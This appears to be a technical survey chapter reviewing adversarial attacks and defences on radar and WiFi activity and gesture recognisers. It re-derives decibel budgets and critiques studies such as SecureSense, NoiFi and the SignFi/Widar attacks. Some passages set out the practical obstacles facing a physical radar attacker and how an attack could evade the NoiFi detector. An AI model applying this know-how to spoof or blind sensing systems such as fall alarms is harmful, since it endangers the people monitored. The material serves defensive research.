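The success rate would depend slightly on whether recordings that already had the target label counted as successes. With equal numbers of each activity, these would make up 20% of a five-activity data set and 7% of a 14-activity one. If they all counted and kept their label, a 90% success rate would mean 87.5% on the other recordings in the first data set and 89% in the second, so the counting rule can't explain most of the result.

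The black-box attack was a transfer attack that used a substitute network, which the group trained by knowledge distillation to reproduce the target's outputs. Because an attacker may have too few recordings, the group produced more with a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates artificial recordings and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones.

Distillation requires outputs from the target, so this attacker has more access than the black-box attackers in the gesture study, who never queried the target network. Those attackers got the label they wanted less often than attackers who had the trained network. The 90% figure is an average, which can hide a similar gap, so it doesn't show that white-box and black-box attacks on fitness recognisers work equally well.

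Xie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had comprehensively examined attacks on millimetre-wave activity recognition. The earlier study by Ozbulak and colleagues covered only hand gestures.

### Why the budget is hard to convert

The success rate comes without a decibel budget, and both types of input make it difficult to calculate one. Most voxels are empty, which causes the same problem as mostly black spectrograms. Suppose a frame has 30 detected points, each in its own voxel with a value of 1, and the other 10,210 voxels are 0. The root mean square is then 0.054. Changing every voxel by only 0.1 gives a perturbation SNR of about −5 dB, which means the perturbation has more than three times the power of the data.

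A change of 0.1 also has no physical counterpart if each voxel holds a count of points. The radar either detects a reflection or doesn't, so an attacker who interferes with the signal can only add or remove whole points. A weak perturbation might change nothing, while a slightly stronger one could create a point.

The heatmaps are stored as colour images, in which each speed has its own colour. If the network reads the red, green and blue values separately, a digital attacker can create colours that do not correspond to any speed, and no radio signal could produce those colours through the normal software. Converting even valid colours to radio power would require the colour scale and the normalisation factor.

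### What a radar attacker would still have to solve

Xie and colleagues changed the voxels and heatmaps directly, so their attacks are digital. They argue that the results suggest the attacks could be used in the real world, but an attacker transmitting a signal would first have to solve several problems.

One difficulty for the attacker is knowing when to start transmitting, because each heatmap covers one repetition of an exercise. Image networks also usually need fixed-size inputs. If the software stretches or compresses each heatmap to fit, the pattern has to last longer for a slow squat than for a fast one, but the attacker must start transmitting when the squat begins, before its length is known.

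Voxel windows have a fixed length, but they overlap. In RadHAR, each frame appears in up to six windows, at a different position in each. A pattern that works at only one position would fool the network in at most one window out of six. An attacker might avoid this limit with a pattern that repeats every ten frames, because it would look the same in every window, but that restriction would probably require a stronger perturbation.

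The transmission must also line up in time with the radar's chirps. If an attacker sends an identical chirp that arrives with a delay τ, the radar places a false object at distance cτ/2, the formula Han and colleagues give for real echoes. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the object by 15 cm. If the AWR1642 sweeps its full 4 GHz, each range bin is 3.75 cm wide, so this error shifts the pattern by four bins.

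The attacker's chirp must also rise in frequency at the right rate. If its slope is wrong by 0.01%, a 40-microsecond chirp ends 400 kHz off, which spreads the false echo over about 16 range bins, or 60 cm.

Speed requires even greater precision, because the radar calculates it from small changes in phase from one chirp to the next. If the attacker's oscillator differs from the radar's by one part in a million, the speed error is 150 metres per second. The radar can't measure such a high speed, so the echo appears at some other speed. To keep the error below 0.15 metres per second, the oscillators would have to agree to within one part in a billion.

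An attacker can avoid much of this by altering the radar's own signal and sending it back, because the returned chirps already have the right slope and frequency. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes this approach. Rapid changes within a chirp alter the apparent distance, and slower changes across chirps alter the apparent speed. The attacker still has to produce the whole pattern, with different speeds at different distances.

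The attack depends on where both the person and the attacker stand. If the person is one metre further from the radar than in the attacker's sample recordings, their echo moves by about 27 range bins, and a pattern designed to overlap the body misses it. The attacker's position matters mainly for voxel-based recognisers, because a point cloud records direction as well as distance. A false echo from the side of the room would enter the wrong voxels. The heatmaps have no axis for direction, so the attacker would have more choice of where to stand.

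A computed perturbation lowers some values and raises others. Adding a false echo is much easier than removing a real one, which requires a signal of equal strength and opposite phase. At 79 GHz, the wavelength is only 3.8 mm, so a movement of one millimetre towards the radar shifts the echo's phase by about half a turn. A signal that cancelled the echo before the movement would reinforce it afterwards. A practical universal perturbation would probably have to work only by adding echoes, a limit the digital attacks didn't have.

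### Related attacks and defences since 2025

Work from 2025 and 2026 studies related problems rather than repeating the fitness experiments. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) cites the chapter by Xie and colleagues but studies attacks on radar imaging made through the waveform. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) studies engineered surfaces that manipulate reflections, and cites mmGuard, a countermeasure to physical attacks on millimetre-wave sensing.

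*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) presents the closest defence to the universal attack, although for a different task. It lets a network that identifies radio modulations reject an input instead of labelling it. The study measures perturbations with the Euclidean norm, so its budgets are easier to convert to decibels than changes to voxels are. Rejection would only partly protect a fall alarm. If the system rejected a recording of a fall and did nothing, the attacker would still have hidden the fall, so a rejection would itself have to alert someone.

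A defender can also exploit the reuse of one pattern by averaging many recordings and subtracting the average of clean ones, which partly cancels the activities but leaves the pattern. If the recordings are independent and the perturbation is 20 dB below their variation, averaging 100 of them would reduce the variation to the same power as the pattern. The defender could then look for the pattern in new recordings, or subtract it. An attacker could alternate between several universal perturbations so that the defender would need more recordings to find each one.

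## First WiFi tests and the defences that followed

The 2020 Doppler study showed that image attacks also work on motion-sensor signals, and in 2021 Ambalkar and colleagues tried them on WiFi. They described their study as the first of adversarial attacks on WiFi activity recognition, although *IS WARS*, which tested attacks by radio interference, dates from the same year. SecureSense, a defence from 2022, trains the classifier to give the same answer with and without an attack. A detector from 2026 leaves the classifier unchanged and is designed to detect altered recordings. Ambalkar and colleagues' experiment and the tests of both defences used digital attacks.

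### Three attacks on a small recurrent network

Ambalkar and colleagues used public recordings of six people, who each performed seven activities for 20 seconds. The labels are "bed", "fall", "pick-up", "run", "sit-down", "stand-up" and "walk". Each input covers two seconds and contains 500 packets with 90 amplitudes per packet, or 45,000 numbers.

The network has a recurrent layer that processes the packets forwards and backwards, an attention layer that learns which moments and features matter most, and four fully connected layers. The layer sizes imply only about 12,000 weights, while the smallest network in the radar gesture study had 650,000. The WiFi network labelled about 85% of the undisturbed test windows correctly and did best on walking. This may overstate its accuracy, because the team doesn't mention keeping windows from the same recording together when splitting them into 90%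 for training and validation and 10% for testing.

Ambalkar and colleagues then ran white-box FGSM, PGD and momentum iteration with ε = 0.00001 and with six larger values from 0.2 to 0.7. At 0.7, all three attacks pushed accuracy below 30%. Guessing among seven equally common activities would score 14%. The two iterative attacks lowered accuracy more than FGSM did. The researchers plot the accuracies in between but don't list them.

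They also don't give the scale of the amplitudes, so the budgets have no definite decibel value. If the inputs had unit variance, the six larger steps would be as follows:

| ε | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation SNR | 14.0 dB | 10.5 dB | 8.0 dB | 6.0 dB | 4.4 dB | 3.1 dB |

The strongest attack would then have half the power of the signal, and the smallest step, at 100 dB, would change almost nothing. No test would fall between 14 and 100 dB, so the study would not show how well a 20 or 40 dB attack works. If the network instead received unscaled amplitudes with a root mean square of 10, a step of 0.7 would be at 23 dB, a far more impressive result.

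The paper's formula for PGD adds another uncertainty. It divides the gradient by its Euclidean length and takes N steps of size ε/N, so the whole attack moves the input a Euclidean distance of at most ε. An FGSM perturbation with the same ε is √45,000 ≈ 212 times as long, or 46.5 dB stronger. PGD could hardly have beaten FGSM with a perturbation that much weaker, so the CleverHans software used in the paper probably ran the more common version of PGD, which limits the change to each input value separately.

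Ambalkar, Zhao and colleagues tested a defence in a follow-up, *Adversarial Attack and Defense for WiFi-based Apnea Detection System* (2023), which used a Raspberry Pi and a router to detect pauses in breathing. Momentum iteration with ε = 0.8 reduced their network's accuracy from 85% to 25%, and adversarial training raised it to 51%. If the network only had to separate apnea from normal breathing, and both were equally common, random guessing would be about as accurate. The team don't mention whether they recomputed the attack on the retrained network, as a white-box attacker would.

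### How SecureSense trains a network

*SecureSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) raises three objections to ordinary adversarial training. The defender doesn't know how strong the attack will be, lowering the loss on attacked recordings can interfere with learning the clean ones, and the protection is limited, especially against attacks that combine FGSM with random noise or change only one antenna's data. The paper's method, which also appeared in a 2024 journal version, trains the network to meet a milder requirement, that its predictions for clean and altered versions of a recording agree.

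For each training recording x, the software makes two altered copies. It computes one with FGSM and makes the other by adding Gaussian noise of strength τ. The network converts the three versions into three lists of probabilities, p for the clean recording, p_F for the FGSM copy and p_G for the noisy copy. With p̄ as the average of the three lists, the training loss is

$$L = -\log p(y) + \frac{1}{3}\left[D(p\,\|\,\bar{p}) + D(p_F\,\|\,\bar{p}) + D(p_G\,\|\,\bar{p})\right]$$

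where

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean recording, where y is the correct label. Each D measures how far one list is from the average and is zero when the two are identical. Together, the three D terms form the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence doesn't contain the correct label, so a network could bring it to zero by giving every recording the same probabilities, but the first term prevents this.

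Suppose the network must classify a recording of a fall as either "fall" or "walk". It gives "fall" a probability of 0.9 on the clean and noisy versions but 0.3 on the FGSM copy, so the average is 0.7. The ordinary loss is −log 0.9 = 0.11. The clean and noisy probability lists are each 0.12 from the average and the FGSM list is 0.34 from it, so the consistency term is 0.19. Ordinary adversarial training would instead add the loss on the FGSM copy, −log 0.3 = 1.20. That loss grows without limit as the probability of "fall" approaches zero, while the consistency term cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.1. This difference may explain why Yang and colleagues found SecureSense more stable to train.

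They also chose the average over comparing every pair of lists because it needs fewer terms. Both approaches need three terms with two altered copies, but adding a third kind of attack raises the count to four for the average and six for the pairwise comparison. Training takes about three times as long as usual, but the finished network runs at its normal speed.

### Accuracy with and without the defence

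Yang and colleagues tested how well a convolutional network recognised the six activities in NTU-Fi HAR and identified 12 people from recordings of them walking between two routers. They had 400 recordings of each activity but only 60 of each person. The table gives accuracy under FGSM. Its decibel column assumes the inputs have unit variance, because the paper doesn't give their scale. The adversarial training column is for a network trained on both clean and FGSM-perturbed recordings.

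| ε | Perturbation SNR | Activities, no defence | Activities, adversarial training | Activities, SecureSense | People, no defence | People, SecureSense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no attack | 96.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| 0.05 | 26.0 dB | 71.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 65.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.10 | 20.0 dB | 35.6% | 93.9% | 98.5% | 43.6% | 89.0% |
| 0.15 | 16.5 dB | 14.8% | 87.9% | 95.1% | 23.8% | 82.6% |
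| 0.20 | 14.0 dB | 9.8% | 78.8% | 92.4% | 14.3% | 77.1% |
| 0.25 | 12.0 dB | 5.3% | 68.2% | 85.2% | 7.7% | 70.1% |
| 0.30 | 10.5 dB | 4.5% | 58.3% | 80.3% | 4.6% | 62.6% |

SecureSense's improvement against FGSM is far too large to be chance, but its small gain on undisturbed activities, from 96.6% to 98.1%, is less certain. Twenty per cent of 2,400 recordings would give a test set of 480, but the percentages for SecureSense and the undefended network fit a test set of 264. On a test set of that size, the gain would be four recordings.

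The experiment also tested random noise, a control that the 2021 study lacked. Noise with a standard deviation of τ = 0.3 has the same power as FGSM with ε = 0.3, whatever the scale of the data. The undefended activity network was 93.6% accurate with this noise and 4.5% accurate under FGSM. Noise with τ = 2 has 400 times the power of FGSM with ε = 0.1, but it lowered accuracy only to 51.9%, while FGSM lowered it to 35.6%.

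Yang and colleagues call the noise a black-box attack and its combination with FGSM a bimodal attack. The next table gives accuracy averaged over seven attack strengths, including zero.

| Attack | Activities, no defence | Activities, SecureSense | People, no defence | People, SecureSense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 85.7% | 98.7% | 85.0% | 94.2% |
| FGSM | 34.0% | 92.6% | 35.7% | 81.4% |
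| FGSM and noise | 37.0% | 92.3% | 37.0% | 81.0% |

Against the undefended networks, the combination was slightly weaker than FGSM alone, although they had expected it to be more harmful than either part. At the highest strength, it reduced the activity network's accuracy to 15.9%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six activities, while FGSM alone reduced it to 4.5%. The extra noise probably disrupted some of the pattern that FGSM had computed.

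A further test changed only part of each walking recording. A step of 0.3 on a single subcarrier had almost no effect. The same step on one of the three antennas cut the undefended network's accuracy to 49.5%, compared with 82.4% for SecureSense. This roughly fits Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, which implies that a step of 0.3 on one antenna should do about as much as a step of 0.1 on all three, which left accuracy at 43.6%. The one-antenna attack uses three times the total power.

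SecureSense's lead over other defences is less clear. Defense-GAN, which uses a generative network to remove perturbations before classification, averaged 89.7% under FGSM and slightly outperformed SecureSense at the two largest steps. The figures for MagNet, another defence that cleans the input, may contain an error. Its accuracy rises from 46.2% to 65.5% as the attack grows from 0.20 to 0.25, and its last two values are identical to another method's in the same table.

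### The attacks missing from the evaluation

Yang and colleagues trained SecureSense on FGSM and Gaussian noise, and tested it on each separately and on both together. They did not adapt any of these attacks to the defence. SecureSense adds nothing to the network after training, so an adapted attack would be easy to design. A white-box attacker could run PGD on the trained network.

That test matters because networks trained on FGSM examples can overfit to them and still fail under PGD, as Mądry and colleagues found. The gradient of the loss can be misleading near a recording, so one large step may fail to fool the network where many small steps succeed. The 80.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 is therefore an upper limit on SecureSense's worst-case accuracy at that budget, which could be much lower.

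One experiment tests an attacker whose settings the defender doesn't know. For every training epoch and every test run, the software drew ε at random between 0 and 0.3 and τ between 0 and 2. Over five runs, SecureSense averaged 94.0% under FGSM and the undefended network 30.1%. But training and testing used the same ranges, so the defender knew in advance how strong the attack could get. The paper also doesn't specify whether the FGSM examples in the tests were computed from the gradients of the defended network or the undefended one. If it was the undefended one, the results describe a transfer attack.

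### Detecting a perturbation by shuffling it

Unlike SecureSense, which tries to make attacks harmless, NoiFi tries to detect them. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, mainly from Virginia Tech, presented it in *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?* in June 2026. NoiFi relies on what they call structural fragility: a computed perturbation works because of how its values are arranged, so rearranging them makes it lose its effect.

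If a network feature is a weighted sum of four inputs with weights 1, −2, 3 and −4, an FGSM perturbation with a step of 0.1 matches the signs of the weights, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and moves the feature by 1.0. The same four values can be arranged in five other ways, which move it by 0.4, 0, 0, −0.4 and −1.0, an average of −0.2. With 45,000 inputs, almost every shuffle has an effect near the middle of the possible range, far from that of the original order. Random noise already has an effect near the middle, so shuffling it changes little.

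NoiFi applies this idea in four steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean CSI from noisy copies, reconstructs the recording. Subtracting the reconstruction from the input leaves an estimate of the noise, η.
2. The software shuffles the values of η five times, which keeps its power the same.
3. It feeds η and the five shuffled versions to the activity classifier and reads 512 features from the layer before the output.
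4. It computes the average distance between the features of η and those of the shuffled versions, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

With F for the features and N for the number of shuffles, the score is

$$A(\eta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|F(\eta) - F(\eta_i)\|_2$$

A high score means that the arrangement of the noise matters to this classifier. The defender needs access to the classifier's internal layers and some clean recordings but doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know which attack to expect. The check takes about 10 milliseconds.

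### Detection rates and false alarms

Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on the same seven-activity recordings that Ambalkar and colleagues had attacked, and on WiFi recordings of a robotic arm following eight paths. Each attack produced 100 perturbations. The table shows the share of perturbations that NoiFi caught with a threshold set to keep false alarms at about 1%. The transfer columns cover perturbations that the attacker computed on a smaller substitute network.

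| Attack | Human activities, white-box | Human activities, transfer | Robotic arm, white-box | Robotic arm, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 99% | 84% | 100% | 97% |
| Universal perturbation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

NoiFi is clearly weakest at detecting FGSM attacks on human activity recognition. White-box FGSM fooled the classifier on 72% of inputs, so at least 27 of the 100 attacks must have both changed the label and escaped detection. Shahriar and colleagues explain that FGSM is a weaker attack and leaves less structure behind. But the universal perturbation also succeeded on 72% of inputs, and NoiFi caught it every time. When the team replaced the robotic-arm classifier with a ResNet, the pattern reversed, with perfect detection for FGSM and slightly worse detection for BIM and PGD. NoiFi's performance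 seems to depend more on the combination of attack, classifier and data than on the attack's strength.

NoiSec, an earlier detector from some of the same researchers, detected an average of 81% of attacks across the eight white-box cases and 77% across the transfer cases. The newer detector raised these averages to 93% and 89%, which are much smaller gains than the 97% and 147% in the paper's summary. NoiSec was better at detecting transferred FGSM attacks on human activity recognition, catching 100% against the newer detector's 45%.

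The false-alarm rate deserves more caution than the detection rate. Shahriar and colleagues made the harmless examples by shuffling the adversarial perturbations and adding them back to clean recordings. This is a fair way to match the power of the two groups, but it suits NoiFi unusually well, because the detector compares noise with shuffled versions of itself and this noise is already shuffled. In real recordings, the autoencoder will sometimes fail to reproduce part of a movement, and what is left over also has structure, which could cause false alarms.

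Further tests measured how well NoiFi separated BIM attacks from three other kinds of harmless noise. Its AUROC, the probability that an attacked recording scores higher than a harmless one, was 1.000 with Gaussian noise, 0.986 with isolated spikes and 0.979 with short bursts. NoiSec's AUROC fell to 0.904 with bursts. These results make it less likely that NoiFi depends on shuffled noise, but they don't establish a false-alarm rate for ordinary use.

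A system that checks each two-second window in turn makes 43,200 checks a day, so even a false alarm rate of 1% would mean 432 false alarms daily. The test's 100 harmless examples are too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one several times as high.

The perturbations in this test were also large. Their Euclidean lengths averaged between 127 and 136 on the human activities. If the inputs lay between 0 and 1, as in a later test in the paper, no recording could have a Euclidean length above √45,000 ≈ 212. The perturbation SNR would then be at most 4.5 dB, which means the perturbation would have over a third of the recording's power.

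### An attacker who knows the detector

Shahriar and colleagues went further than the SecureSense evaluation and designed an attack against their own defence. It looks for a perturbation that changes the label and also has a low anomaly score:

$$\max_{\delta}\ J(\theta, x+\delta, y) - w\,A(\delta)$$

The weight w sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. With w = 0, the attack is an ordinary one that ignores the detector. Because the shuffles are random, the attack averages over many of them at each of its 100 steps. It produces ten candidates per recording and, among those that fool the classifier, keeps the one with the lowest score. Shahriar and colleagues ran it on the human activities with limits on each value from 0.05 to 0.15 and with w from 0 to 100.

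As w increased, fewer attacks changed the label. The successful ones were still easy to detect, with an AUROC close to 1 at every setting. This supports the central idea, since a perturbation that looked the same after shuffling would be much less effective. The results also suggest that NoiFi can catch smaller perturbations. A limit of 0.15 allows a length of at most 32, about 12 dB below the attacks in the main test if both used the same scale.

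But the attacker in this test ignored the detector's first step, the autoencoder, so the paper overstates the case in calling it fully adaptive. The formula scores the perturbation δ itself, while NoiFi examines only η, the part of the input that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A better-informed attacker would include the autoencoder in the calculation and look for a perturbation that the autoencoder would reproduce as part of the movement. Little of that perturbation would remain in η, so the shuffling would reveal little.

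The result is also an AUROC, not a detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms, and the two can differ greatly. Against white-box FGSM attacks on human activities, NoiFi had an AUROC of 0.960 but missed 55% of them at the strict threshold.

Shahriar and colleagues left out attacks that work only by querying the classifier, because such attacks are too slow for live WiFi sensing. One of them, HopSkipJump, needed 8,040 queries and 37 seconds for a single recording. The same standard would exclude their own adaptive attack, whose settings imply about 100,000 passes of shuffled noise through the network per recording. An attacker could avoid this delay by computing a universal perturbation in advance, with the detector's score as part of the objective. NoiFi detected nearly all of the universal perturbations in the main test, but none were designed to evade it.

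## WiFi gesture recognition on SignFi and Widar

The WiFi studies by Ambalkar, Yang and their colleagues give the attacker's step size but not the scale of the inputs, so converting their budgets to decibels requires assumptions. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, set every budget as a ratio of perturbation power to signal power, which converts directly to decibels. They compared FGSM and PGD with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a label. All of their attacks were digital.

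### 276 signs and six gestures

The experiments used two public data sets. In the SignFi subset, one person performed 276 sign language words in a laboratory and again at home. In the Widar subset, three people performed six gestures in a classroom: push and pull, sweep, clap, draw O, zigzag and draw N. A random 80% of each set was used for training and the rest for testing.

| Data | Classes | Repetitions of each | Recordings | Training | Test |
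|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignFi, laboratory | 276 | 20 | 5,520 | 4,416 | 1,104 |
| SignFi, home | 276 | 10 | 2,760 | 2,208 | 552 |
| Widar, one receiver | 6 | 20 per person | 360 | 288 | 72 |

The Widar row could represent six times as many recordings. *FewSense, Towards a Scalable and Cross-Domain Wi-Fi Sensing System Using Few-Shot Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a similar part of Widar and counted 2,160 recordings, because six receivers captured every gesture. The attack study doesn't report how many receivers it used for training. If it pooled recordings from several receivers before the random split, the training and test sets could contain the same performance of a gesture, recorded from different angles. Even 2,160 recordings would be less than 1% of the full data set, which has 258,000 according to IEEE DataPort's *Widar 3.0* page.

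Each input covers 200 packets, three antenna pairs and 30 groups of subcarriers. According to the paper's text, the network takes only amplitudes, which makes 18,000 numbers per input, but the network diagrams show twice as many. FewSense had the larger input because it included phase as well as amplitude, so either the diagrams come from that study or the attacked network also used phase. If it did use phase, the decibel figures would mix amplitudes with angles.

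The attacked network is a version of AlexNet, an early image-classification network, with five convolutional layers. Without an attack, it correctly labelled about 98.6% of the SignFi test recordings and all of the Widar ones.

### Dropping the sign matters more than adding steps

The main white-box comparison used SignFi and counted any wrong label as a success. Yin and colleagues plot success rates for PSR values from 0 to 0.0005 and give exact rates for the largest, which corresponds to a perturbation SNR of 33 dB. At that value, the perturbation's L2 norm is 2.2% of the recording's.

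| Attack at 33 dB | Gradient computations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0 | about 0% |
| FGSM | 1 | 61.4% |
| PGD, one step | 1 | 86.3% |
| PGD, two steps | 2 | 86.3% |
| PGD, three steps | 3 | 89.5% |
| DeepFool | varies | 91.2% |

The abstract gives a higher white-box figure, 97.0%, without a budget.

Yin and colleagues credit PGD's advantage over FGSM to the greater care with which it builds the perturbation. But one-step PGD computes the same gradient as FGSM, once, and spends the same power. Their version of PGD with N steps and an allowed length e is

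$$g \leftarrow g + \frac{e}{\sqrt{N}}\,\frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_2}, \qquad \delta = e\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The first operation repeats N times, and the second scales the total to the budget. With N = 1, the attack takes one step of length e along the gradient, while FGSM takes a step of the same length along the gradient's sign. This difference in direction alone accounts for 25 percentage points, and two more steps added only three points.

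Using only the sign of the gradient can weaken an attack by more than the 2 dB expected for normally distributed gradients if a few inputs have much steeper gradients than the rest, because FGSM puts as much power into the inputs that hardly matter as into those that matter most. The gradients may well be uneven in this way, since a sign-language gesture lasts for only part of a recording, but the study doesn't plot them. Whatever the cause, a study that measures its perturbation budget in decibels and tests only FGSM can make a WiFi recognition network look considerably safer than it is.

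This PGD is also weaker than it could be, because it has no random starts and doesn't shrink the perturbation back to the allowed length between steps. If all three steps of the three-step version point the same way, the attack computes its last gradient with a perturbation 1.15 times the allowed length, then shrinks the result. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used about 500 gradient computations per recording, so three steps are few by comparison.

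### How small DeepFool's perturbations were

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the average length of DeepFool's perturbations for every network they attacked. Yin and colleagues don't report this average and plot only the share of recordings on which DeepFool fooled the classifier at each perturbation budget.

That share still limits the median. A success at 33 dB means that a perturbation no larger than 2.2% of the recording changes its label, whether they counted the perturbations that were small enough or rescaled each one to the budget. Such a perturbation exists for at least 91.2% of the recordings, so the median is at most 2.2%. The average could be higher, because nothing limits the remaining recordings. If the 91.2% needed 1% on average and the others 20%, the overall average would be 2.7%.

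FGSM missed at least 30% of the recordings that a perturbation of this size could make the network misclassify. Three-step PGD missed very few of those that DeepFool found. The gap between PGD and DeepFool is 1.7 percentage points, about 19 recordings in the laboratory test set or nine in the home one, and the study doesn't specify which room it used. Following the gradient in three steps therefore worked about as well against this undefended network as searching for the nearest boundary.

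As with the radar sensors, the signal power in the decibel figures includes a constant level. One plotted recording has amplitudes between roughly 0.4 and 1, and variation around the average can account for at most 18% of the power of a signal in that range. If the other inputs are similar, the 33 dB budget is at most about 26 dB relative to the variation alone, and lower if the signal varies less.

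### Forcing one chosen gesture

In the targeted tests on Widar, the attacker tried to get every gesture labelled "draw O", using a slightly larger budget of 31.7 dB. The table gives the share of each gesture's samples that received that label.

| Real gesture | FGSM | PGD, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Push and pull | 16% | 80% |
| Sweep | 12% | 95% |
| Clap | 20% | 97% |
| Zigzag | 20% | 100% |
| Draw N | 28% | 100% |
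| Average | 19% | 94% |

Yin and colleagues report success rates of 21% and 78.8%. The second figure is the error rate over all six gestures, including "draw O", the label the attacker wanted. PGD left every "draw O" recording correctly labeled, and the error rate counts these as failures. On the other five gestures, PGD succeeded 94% of the time.

FGSM also made the network label 56% of the real "draw O" recordings as "sweep", although the attack was meant to make "draw O" more probable. Evidently, the gradient at the original recording did not reliably predict the effect of a full step.

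The study concludes that targeted attacks need larger perturbations than untargeted ones, but its experiments don't isolate the difference. The white-box untargeted results come from SignFi and the targeted ones from Widar, so the aim, the data and the number of classes all changed together. PGD did slightly better at the harder, targeted task, with 94% against 89.5%, on a perturbation budget only 1.3 dB larger. The conclusion does hold for perfect attacks on the same recordings, since every targeted success on a recording from another class is also an untargeted success.

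### Attacks without the trained network

For the black-box attacks, the attacker trains a substitute network and uses it to compute a universal perturbation. The attacker uses the usual algorithm, applying DeepFool to each recording, but scales the perturbation to the budget only at the end.

The attacker in the first test knows the 276 signs and the network's design but has recordings only from another room. A network trained on the home recordings labelled only 9% of the laboratory recordings correctly, and one trained on the laboratory recordings labelled only 7.8% of the home recordings correctly. Even so, with a budget of 17 dB, a pattern computed on the home network fooled the laboratory network in 89.0% of cases, and the reverse attack succeeded in 94.8%. Random noise of the same power was much less effective.

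The success rate was only slightly lower than in the white-box attacks, but the perturbation had 40 times the power (16 dB more). The extra power compensates for both the attacker's lack of access to the trained network and the need for one pattern to work on every recording. These two effects can't be separated without a test of universal perturbations computed on the target network itself. The same person made the signs in both rooms, so the experiment shows that the attack transfers to new surroundings but doesn't test whether it transfers to a new person.

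In a second test, the substitute could also have a different architecture. The researchers used four designs: the original, two variants with different layer sizes, and VGG19, a deeper image network. They paired each network from the home data with each one from the laboratory data. At 18 dB, the 16 pairs averaged 89.4% and ranged from 67%, for two VGG19 networks, to 100%. Knowing the architecture brought no benefit, as the four matching pairs averaged 84.5% and the 12 mismatched pairs averaged 91%.

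The third attacker doesn't know which gestures the system recognises. This attacker places a receiver nearby, records the same transmissions as the system's receiver, and sorts the recordings with k-means, which puts each recording in the group whose average is closest. The group numbers then serve as labels for training the substitute. On Widar, the resulting patterns succeeded in 80% of cases on average, about as often as a pattern from correctly labelled data. Varying the number of groups from three to nine made little difference. The substitute apparently only needs to learn how the recordings differ.

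Random noise fooled the Widar network in 40% of cases, so the computed pattern, at 80%, was only twice as effective as noise. The tested budgets went up to 15 dB, and the study doesn't specify which of them the two averages cover. It also doesn't mention whether the attacker recorded the same performances that were later used in the test, which would make the attack easier.

Yin and colleagues present the black-box attacks as more practical than the white-box ones, but they assume an unusual attacker who can write to the network's input but not read it. Malware on the device could probably do both. The assumption makes more sense for an attacker who transmits the pattern by radio, a case they leave to future work. They also argue that a low PSR keeps an attack hidden because a stronger signal would cause errors in the WiFi data. This applies only to transmitted attacks, since changing stored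 CSI can't affect data that the receiver has already decoded.

### The cost of the defences

The study tests two defences on SignFi. The first is adversarial training, with clean recordings mixed in. Accuracy on undisturbed recordings depended heavily on which attack the researchers trained against and at what budget:

| Attack used in training | 30 dB | 25 dB | 23 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.1% | 91.4% | 71.7% |
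| PGD, 4 steps | 86.7% | 74.2% | 0.22% |
| PGD, 8 steps | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.09% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 69.7% | 74.8% | 0.02% |
| PGD, 16 steps | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.90% |

Some figures in the last column may be wrong. An accuracy of 0.02% is less than one correct recording out of 1,104, so either the test set was larger than the text implies or some values are fractions mislabeled as percentages. In either case, training against PGD with four to ten steps failed at 23 dB. Yin and colleagues explain that stronger adversarial examples raise the loss and stop the training from converging. Adversarial training did not have this problem in the SecureSense study, where accuracy on clean recordings of six activities stayed at 98%. But that study trained only against FGSM and had hundreds of recordings of each activity, while a SignFi network has at most about 16 training recordings of each sign.

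The other defence, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the training recordings. To classify a recording, the trained system makes many noisy copies, classifies each one and outputs the most common label. If the vote is too close to be statistically reliable, it gives no label.

Smoothing barely reduced accuracy over a wide range of noise levels. With training noise between 3 and 7 dB below the signal, the network labelled 97.9% to 98.8% of recordings correctly. Accuracy fell to 92.5% when the noise was as strong as the signal and to 85.9% when it had one and a half times the signal's power.

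Smoothing was also much faster to train. Based on the study's times per round, it took about nine minutes, compared with 3.1 hours for FGSM training and 4.2 hours for four-step PGD training. However, a smoothed network takes longer to classify a gesture once trained, because it has to classify every noisy copy, while an adversarially trained network classifies the gesture only once.

### DeepFool against networks trained on other attacks

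Yin and colleagues then attacked three defended networks at 33 dB: the two adversarially trained at 30 dB against FGSM and four-step PGD, and the one smoothed with noise 3 dB below the signal. None of the networks had been trained against DeepFool.

The success rates appear to exclude recordings that a network already mislabels, since FGSM's success rate against the PGD-trained network is only 8%, while that network mislabels 13.3% of clean recordings. If so, accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. The last column gives this accuracy for the most successful of the three attacks.

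| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM success | PGD success | DeepFool success | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.6% | 61.4% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 9% |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 93.1% | 6% | 14.8% | 74.9% | 23% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 86.7% | 8% | 13.6% | 45.6% | 47% |
| Smoothing | 98.8% | 7% | 29.1% | 13.8% | 70% |

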